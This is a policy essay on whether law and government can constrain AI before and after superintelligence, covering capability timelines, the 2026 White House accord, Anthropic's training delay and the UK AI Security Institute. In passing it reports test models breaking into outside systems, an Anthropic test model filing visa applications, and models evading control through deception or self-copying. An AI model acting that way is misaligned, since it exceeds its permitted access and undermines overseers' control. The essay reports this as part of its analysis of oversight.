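# Can law and government constrain AI development before and after superintelligence?

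## What the question asks, and how fast AI is moving

Governments influence the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, public money, trade controls, treaties and pledges they obtain from companies. Most of these instruments are designed for a technology built by a small number of identifiable firms that a court or ministry can give orders to. Some forecasters expect AI to surpass people at nearly every kind of intellectual work within a few years. A law that can constrain a company may not constrain such a system, and a law that takes four years to write may come into force after the system exists. Assessing a legal constraint on AI therefore means finding out who or what it can control and whether it will take effect in time.

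Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from a research group, the AI Futures Project, uses almost the same threshold for "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which it defines as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The US administration has used the capitalized phrase "Super Intelligence" more broadly since September 2026, as its name for all AI, however modest.

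A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Compute means either the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI, or the amount of calculation done with them. Engineers measure calculation in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Several laws define which models they cover by the total FLOP used in training, with a threshold such as 10^25.

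Automated AI research is the use of AI to improve AI, by writing code, running experiments and eventually choosing which experiments to run. If each generation of models shortens the time needed to build the next, the gains compound, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study of the effects of such a speed-up, some economic models predict that it could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. Parliaments would still meet at their usual intervals, so much more could change between sittings.

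### Before and after

Law constrains a company when a legislature writes a rule, an official notices a breach, and a court orders a penalty that the company wants to avoid and the state can collect. Frontier developers are easy to constrain this way because they have offices, bank accounts, shareholders, and executives who want to avoid prison. According to LessWrong's reference page on regulation and AI risk, the legal scholar Matthew Scherer argued in 2015 that AI could be regulated because governments and large corporations had become so prominent in its development. An older worry was that such research could go on unseen in a garage. While people still build AI, the law only has to reach those people, and the AI itself doesn't have to understand the law or care about it.

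Every step of that mechanism gets weaker once an AI can outthink the people who enforce the rule. It could find a loophole that the drafters did not foresee, or hide a breach from inspectors. A fine can't deter a system that owns nothing. A court can still order the developer to shut the system down, but that works only to the extent that the developer still controls it. Lawyers and philosophers have therefore proposed different ideas for this later period, such as training AI to obey the law, or letting AI systems make contracts and own property so that they have something to lose. People would have to put these ideas into practice before superintelligence, while they are still in charge.

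The line between the periods before and after superintelligence is blurry. A company whose research is mostly automated is still a legal person, and its executives still answer subpoenas, but they may understand less and less of what its systems are doing. Officials will also have AI to help them, though it may be weaker than the developers' AI.

In the first period governments have four tools:

- Signalling: a government tells developers what it expects of them or what it may do later, and may ask them to sign a pledge.
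- Funding: a government pays for research or testing that companies would not pay for themselves.
- Impeding projects: a government forbids, delays or licenses certain models or certain kinds of research.
- Controlling chips: a government decides who may buy or use the hardware that training needs.

These measures differ in how fast a government can use them and how hard they are to escape. A minister can send a signal in an afternoon, but a company can easily ignore it. Impeding projects has more force but has long faced an objection. According to LessWrong's summary, Kaushal and Nolan argued in 2015 that rules on developing human-level AI would give a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt them, and they preferred that governments fund projects that meet set criteria. The objection applies less to a rule that binds all the leading developers, or to a control on something every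 project needs, such as chips.

### Measuring the speed

A law that takes three years to work is soon enough if superintelligence is thirty years away, but not if it is two. Much of the best recent evidence on how soon superintelligence could arrive comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining the model learns to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Pretraining loss is a score for the first stage alone. Over a text of N tokens it is

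L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens),

the average surprise of the model at each next token, so lower is better. Perplexity is e^L, and log-perplexity is therefore just another name for the loss. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model can compress the information in text, and calls it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

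Companies rarely publish their models' log-perplexity. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for the models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. He said that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the help this gave to competitors. All 13 models were scored on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Two days later, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with a single bend to the scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Until February 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times faster, so six months brought about as much improvement as three and a half years had before.

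The sevenfold ratio overstates how much AI progress has sped up, because it divides by a very shallow old slope. That slope is shallow partly because OpenAI was making its progress elsewhere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure although almost three years separate them. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

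gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then gained the benefits of two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the steep stretch reflects a company catching up and will flatten out. gw does not insist that this is true, but treats it as the default explanation unless another is better supported.

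Two broader indexes of AI capability, ECI and MCI, show no such break. On December 5, METR's researchers suggested a possible reason. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model that gets better at predicting text doesn't necessarily get better at solving problems by the same amount. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis, from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. The loss data are probably good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining progress accelerated sharply in 2026, but weak evidence that overall progress sped up by any particular factor.

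METR has estimated overall progress at a different company, Anthropic. It spent part of the autumn inside the company, with unusually wide access, and tried to work out how much AI was speeding up research there. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings. METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI's own contribution accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing.

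Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR adds that much of what its evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations.

One such reading needs only public data. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of notes begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's models began improving twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance with research were the cause, one might expect the leading edge to have sped up twice, to four times the original trend, but it did not. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited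 from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. This seems like a serious alternative, and it matters because a one-time jump, unlike recursive self-improvement, does not cause further acceleration.

### Forecasts for 2027, and the case for more time

The AI Futures Project assumed METR's estimate was correct and recalculated. Its forecasters focus on what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They extended several trends and got these results.

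| What the forecasters extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing what research to do, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| AI's boost to software research per point of capability on the ECI index | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI adds to their work, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
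| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Only the full model includes the effect of automation speeding up further automation, which is partly why its date is early. The date moves later when the forecasters also require the model to match a smaller speed-up for May 2026. Overall, the forecasters all now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

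These five dates are less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than any other source, so if nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, much of the shift disappears. They also published quickly, warned of possible modeling errors, and openly argue for a pause. But OpenAI released its loss data after their forecast, and those data concern another company and point in the same direction.

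Past forecasts also give some reason not to dismiss the early dates. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the last 18 months of progress and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself had mostly underestimated its speed. Only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. What they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

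By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report on its model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own laboratory. AI was automating some components of the work, and humans remained involved. Then, in a *Financial Times* interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in the five weeks after October 13.

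The two statements do not quite contradict each other. Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps researchers design, tune and debug its successors, and *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he stopped short of claiming that the loop runs on its own. AI can do a lot of a laboratory's work while some slow human step still sets the overall pace. But a company writing a safety report also has reason to find little acceleration, because acceleration counts as a risk, while an executive explaining a string of product launches has reason to find a lot. A regulator relying on companies' own accounts would have trouble deciding which one to act on.

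Judgment is probably the slow human step, if there is one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's best-known measurement, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a human. In the original version, that length doubled every four months. The update added open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were asked to design new tests of AI and produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs answers that a machine can check, which coding and mathematics have but the choice of a new research direction does not.

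Newsroom America reports that computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He and Arvind Narayanan had already argued, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that the pace of AI's effects depends mostly on how fast people and organizations adopt it. Hospitals, courts and firms take years to reorganize their work around a new tool, which gives institutions time to adapt.

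How much time legislators have depends largely on where the danger is. If AI does harm by spreading through the economy, slow adoption gives them time. The AI Futures Project is worried about what happens inside a frontier developer, where slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, offers no protection because only the organization building the AI has to adapt. So a reader could accept both the 2027 dates and the claim that institutions set the pace of AI's effects, and conclude that an ordinary statute would come in time to address employment but too late to address automated AI research.

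### Sputnik moments

The worry that law will start too late is older than any of these measurements. According to a LessWrong summary, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt suggested in 2012 that states might need an AGI "Sputnik moment" before they could regulate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Such a moment would be an achievement that makes the possibility of AGI evident to the public and policy makers, as the Soviet satellite of 1957 did for space. Full human-level AI might follow soon after, while negotiating a new kind of arms control treaty would take considerably longer. Regulation would then become politically possible too late for a treaty to be ready in time.

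The argument resembles the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to steer while nobody yet knows what is wrong with it. It compares two durations, and either could turn out differently. For example, the warning could come early. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is an obvious candidate for the Sputnik moment, and four years later forecasters still put Top-Expert-Dominating AI in the future. Four years is enough time to pass a statute, so if governments have little in force by now, Goertzel and Pitt's countdown is only part of the explanation.

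Negotiation could also go faster than usual. Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2009 that AGI would be so destabilizing that world leaders might cooperate more than they normally would. Mark Gubrud had suggested in 1997 that advanced technology could instead make countries more self-reliant and cooperation harder. The argument is also about treaties, and a government can restrict exports or fund a laboratory without waiting for any rival to sign. Even for treaties, the lesson may be to draft the text in advance, so that only the signing is left.

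### A test for each law

We can compare a law or proposal with the pace of AI development using five facts: when it was proposed, when it came into force, when an authority first enforced it, whom it binds, and how much delay or safety it produced.

Three dates matter because a law can stall before it passes, before its duties begin, or before an authority enforces it. Suppose a legislator introduces a bill in December 2026, it passes in a year, and its duties begin a year after that. It would start to bind in December 2028, later than every date in the AI Futures Project's table. Even then it might have little effect, because a statute that no authority has yet enforced mainly restrains companies that would have behaved anyway. Some instruments skip stages. A pledge has no enforcement date, and an export rule can take effect almost as soon as a ministry publishes it.

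A law's scope matters as much as its timing. A rule may cover only developers above a certain size, those that signed it, or those in one country, leaving all others free to continue. It may also apply to a model's release but not to the developer's internal use of it, which is where automated AI research happens.

How much delay or safety the law produced is the hardest of the five to establish, because we have to guess what developers would have done without it. Six months of delay adds little safety if nobody uses the time to make the next model easier to control, and a testing requirement can make models safer without delaying any release. The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. If METR is right that Anthropic now moves at twice its old speed, a one-month pause in late 2026 would hold back about as much progress as a two-month pause in 2024.

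## Voluntary pledges: the White House accord of September 2026

Signalling is the quickest of the four tools, and the US government took about a week to use it in September 2026. On September 29, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on safety. Despite its title, the accord concerns today's frontier models. The same day, Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the official term. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump also asked Congress to write the term into law.

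The six signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. They agreed on a text of fewer than 400 words. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it sets out for companies training and deploying frontier models:

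1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the company should make sure that its models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
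3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and oversees the repairs.

The clause about break-ins came soon after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models being tested had got into systems outside the test environment.

Large companies already check their financial accounts in a similar way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The first layer also covers more than many AI rules do, because it begins during training, before a model goes on sale. But the accord does not limit what a company may train or how much of its research it may automate.

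### A pledge without an enforcer

The companies largely wrote the text. The idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch, and Huang gathered support for it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos came to the lunch, but neither company signed. Microsoft's absence from the accord is the more awkward, since it develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

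The accord contains no penalty and names nobody with the power to impose one. Trump called it "morally binding". In AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the French lawyer Eric Barbry asks, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He also argues that nobody can simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation are growing. He has a point, because under ordinary US law a company that breaks a public promise about safety may face claims that it deceived its customers or investors. Such a claim would come only after the breach, though, and a breach would be hard to prove when the promise is as loosely worded as this one.

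A voluntary pledge works best when companies expect something worse if they ignore it. The accord's last paragraph makes a mild threat of this kind by saying that turning the four steps into law may make sense over time. Trump weakened that threat the same day by promising that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They also report that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised them before.

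Recent evidence makes it doubtful that internal checks can work without outside pressure. Also on September 29, as Basu recounts, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The kind of internal team the accord describes might have given the same warnings to the same executives. The board committee, by contrast, could have made a difference if its members had been willing to overrule management.

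### The deadlines of December 3

Trump followed up by appointing a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its first action, in October, was to tell AI companies to report rogue behavior and correct it at once, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The task force then held its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The officials commissioned a report on AI risk but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

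The accord contained no dates. On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, based on the White House's statement.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
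| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These deadlines are short by government standards, with the first three falling about three months after the signing, but they are also easy to meet. As Stan points out, the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could sign a contract on December 31, receive the audit in 2028, and still have kept its promise. By then, if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, AI may already be doing the research. The fifth commitment is weaker still, since it says only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, in the White House's words as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI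 task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A second gap concerns the auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord leaves open who is qualified to audit, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped to design its safety controls. It could also exclude the largest risks from the audit, and customers might still read a favorable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Schellman sells such audits and would profit from stricter standards, but the gap is real. The six companies have less than a month to choose an auditor, while financial auditors took decades to settle what independence means.

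### Quick to make, quick to undo

In July 2023 the Biden administration had obtained similar voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to have their models tested inside and outside the company before release, to protect the models from theft, and to share information about risks. The companies intended these promises to last until regulation covered the same issues. Four of the seven signed again in 2026, but Amazon and Microsoft did not.

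Three months later President Joe Biden went further with Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a class of powerful general models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. The definition also covers models that could evade human control through deception. Developers of the largest models, trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, had to tell the government about their training plans and the results of their safety tests. Biden created this legal duty without a vote in Congress by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defense.

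Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. A president can issue or revoke an executive order without Congress. A statute takes far longer to pass, but a new president cannot cancel it alone.

Since then the federal government has rebuilt some of this on a voluntary basis. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which national security agencies can examine the models most capable of hacking during a 30-day review window. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies may decline and that the agencies cannot block a launch. The accord followed in September. The one binding duty the government had created since the first pledges, more than three years earlier, was gone, and it was again asking companies to promise outside checks on their models.

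Being able to reverse a rule quickly has some value when the technology moves this fast. A rule written for the models of 2023 may not suit those of 2027, and officials can correct an executive order in a day. But a developer deciding whether to spend a year building a safety department needs to know that the rule will still exist when the department is ready.

### What a six-week delay buys

These pledges all concern checks and don't commit any company to slowing down, so the best evidence on voluntary slowing comes from what companies have done on their own. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said pacing could include not training a model at all. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the subject, was published by employees of frontier developers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz,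 2026) links to the letter in discussing what pacing would mean in practice.

The clearest case is Anthropic's. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his main reasons, which were to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights better. Anyone who copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law that requires every frontier developer to wait longer, for 60 to 90 days.

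Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's model estimates a much smaller delay for the world as a whole, with dangerous capabilities arriving a median of two to three days later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low.

The two figures are compatible because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. During the delay, researchers can still test new training methods on small models and apply reinforcement learning to the base models they already have, with help from existing AI. The January run can use whatever they learned after November. The resulting model should therefore be somewhat better than one started six weeks earlier, which makes up for part of the delay.

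The company cannot recover the new model's help with research during those weeks. If the new model would make research 6% faster than its predecessor does, going without it for 42 days delays progress by about 2.5 days. The AI Futures Project's model is more elaborate, but this rough calculation shows how a long pause in one activity can produce a short overall delay.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect, although it looks smaller. The forecasters expect that if Anthropic applied it to every new model as AI takes over research, it would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Each wait would delay the use of a new model for research, the step that recursive self-improvement depends on, so research would always run on models at least two weeks behind the newest one. Later waits would slow research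 more because AI would be doing more of the work.

Both estimates are very uncertain, as the project's forecasts usually are. A voluntary wait is also weak because Anthropic can shorten or drop it just when a competitor pulls ahead, and the competitor need not wait at all. Since the leading companies are only months apart, a long enough pause by one of them mostly changes which company gets there first.

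Six weeks spent making the next model harder to steal could be worth far more than a three-day delay, and delay was not the main purpose. The forecasters' figure leaves out this security benefit, and no one outside Anthropic has shown how large it is. The financial cost of this restraint seems to have been modest. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down at all.

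### Material for a later law

The better argument for signalling is that it can make a later law easier to write and pass. A statute that requires audits can't work until somebody knows how to audit a frontier model, and passing the statute doesn't create that skill. If six companies hire auditors by the end of December, those auditors will learn what evidence they need and which requests the companies resist. A legislature could then use that experience to define independence. Companies that have already paid for audits also have less reason to fight a law that imposes the same cost on competitors such as Microsoft.

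Lawmakers have reused this kind of text before. After Biden's order was revoked, California's legislature put the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP into SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. The 2023 pledges came only three months before the order, which suggests that a government can use a voluntary promise as a first step.

Basu contrasts Amodei, who stressed that the accord was only "a start", with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated it as sufficient and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute at Harvard, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Which of these views proves right depends largely on Congress. If Congress wants to legislate, the accord could save it some months of drafting and give it a small profession of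 auditors to call on, but a Congress that doesn't can cite the same four commitments as proof that no law is necessary.

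## Public money for safety research: the UK AI Security Institute

Governments can hire people to check AI companies' promises, as the United Kingdom has done since 2023 through its AI Security Institute, a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute tests leading models, funds research on making AI safer, and tells ministers what it finds. It cannot order companies to do anything. Long before it existed, some writers argued that governments should spend money on safe AI instead of regulating, although they had a different kind of spending in mind.

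### The case for paying instead of forbidding

In *Accelerating AI*, the legal scholar McGinnis (2010) argued that if the United States gave up research that could lead to human-level AI, rival states would have a stronger reason to pursue it, because AI brings military power. He thought inspectors would find a global ban harder to verify than a ban on nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon uses few technologies and takes a lot of infrastructure to build, whereas many routes might lead to human-level AI, and he believed a group with a college's budget could follow one of them. A ban would therefore restrain only the countries that chose to honor it.

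McGinnis was also fairly relaxed about AI itself. Evolution gave animals a drive to put themselves first, and he saw no reason why a machine with a different origin should share it. He worried more about an AI that was indifferent to human welfare, and thought programmers could fix this by making it weigh human values. But officials did not know how to make an AI do that. They could not write clear requirements for a safe project, or describe the end product well enough to offer a prize for it.

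His solution was to copy the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research in the US. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would read proposals and choose those that advanced AI and included safeguards. The program would start out "quite modest and inexpensive" and grow if it worked. If the funded projects stayed ahead of other projects, their AI could help guard against more dangerous kinds.

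Kaushal and Nolan's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (Brookings, 2015) objected that rules favor whoever skirts them, because complying takes time while hiding a project or moving it overseas costs little. Most industries could tolerate some evasion. But if the first superhuman AI dominates, a rule that delays the careful team by a few months could decide who wins. Kaushal and Nolan proposed giving money, talent and even formerly classified technology to projects that officials judged both "beneficial" and "safe". The reward had to be far greater than what good teams would give up by applying. Without unprecedented international cooperation, they expected that many countries might see a new Manhattan Project as the logical next step.

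Parts of McGinnis's argument have aged badly. Frontier training now takes data centers full of specialized chips, which are much easier to find than a project in a garage. Programmers have not found a dependable way to make a model weigh human values, and no ordinary research grant can outbid a frontier developer for a talented team. The fear of an arms race has held up better, and so has the point about official ignorance. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be unusually difficult to regulate effectively, even compared with earlier new technologies.

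Both proposals would also have had the awkward side effect of paying people to build more powerful AI. Britain's institute mostly pays people to test AI and study how to control it, so its work adds less to the race to build more powerful systems. But it also gives up the head start that McGinnis was counting on.

### From taskforce to institute in seven months

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the general models behind chatbots. Ministers turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. They could move this fast because a minister can set up a team inside a department using its existing budget. Like Biden's executive order, such a team is easy for a successor to undo.

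Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute has recruited top technical talent despite paying less than private companies. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister.

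The institute's budget is large for a body of this kind. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the 2025 review gave it £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan, and Highways Magazine gives the period as 2026-27 to 2029-30. That averages £60 million a year, close to the £66 million the institute states. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million without giving a period. If the new money covers the same four years, the average rises by half, to £90 million a year.

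The grants started small, as McGinnis advised. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for outside researchers studying misuse of AI and the protection of critical systems. The larger Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, had more than £27 million after new pledges from OpenAI, Microsoft and others, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this. McGinnis wanted such a program to grow only after it had shown results, but research of this kind rarely shows results within a year or two, so the growth probably owed more to urgency.

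Frontier AI developers spend far more than the institute. Its £66 million a year is about $88 million, which a company with annual costs of $10 billion, a low guess for OpenAI in 2026, would spend in a little over three days. The Treasury's October package also includes an offer from OpenAI and Anthropic of up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits would go to a new government laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Credits cost a company less than their face value, but the maximum face value of this offer is about three times the institute's annual funding.

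Testing a model costs far less than training one, so the gap matters less than it seems to. But it affects hiring and makes the institute dependent on AI companies. When the institute needs a company's models and distributes some of that company's money, it has a reason to avoid a public dispute with that company. No evidence has emerged that this has softened any of the institute's findings, though outsiders would have trouble detecting it if it had.

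### Access that others can withdraw

The institute usually receives new models before the public does. It tests, for example, how much they would help someone attack a computer network and how easily a user can get around their safeguards. It also examines whether they can carry out AI research on their own or copy themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit this early testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which companies can choose to fix before release.

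The institute's access to new models depends on goodwill, which lapsed for a time in September 2026. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both firms not to share these models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. It was the second time in a month that the institute had gone without an Anthropic model. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first.

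The administration then reversed its request, The Straits Times reported on October 12, citing the Telegraph (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. That is longer than the 14 days Anthropic now plans to wait before using a new frontier model for its own research, so a model could begin helping to build its successor before the British testers had seen it. This can happen even when access works normally, because the institute tests models before public release but not necessarily before internal use.

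In November a committee of MPs examined these arrangements. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including no legal right to see a model, weak controls on internal use and training, no duty to report incidents, and no power to halt a deployment. The MPs also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

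Within two months, ministers moved toward compelling AI companies by law and then backed away. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that in October they announced plans to change legislation on AI security. They then proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

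Reynolds's worry is reasonable, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and could choose not to sell their newest models in Britain. It is a stronger objection to a law that delays releases than to one that only requires companies to let the institute test their models. The companies already allow such tests and get nothing in return, so a duty to continue would add little burden and hardly seems worth leaving a market over. A repeat of September would be a harder case, because an American company would have to disobey either the British or the American government, and would very likely disobey the British.

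### What the money buys

Funding of this kind has its main effect once a law on frontier models requires skilled evaluators. It does not stop or delay any project, or directly constrain a developer that ignores the institute's findings.

Britain began recruiting evaluators in 2023, before it had any law for them to enforce. A country that passed a testing requirement in 2027 but had no evaluators would have to compete for them with the companies it meant to test. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to be taking over research that year. The institute's staff could train the outside auditors that the White House accord calls for, or the evaluators whom some legislators want to place inside companies. They could also work for a regulator, if Parliament ever creates one.

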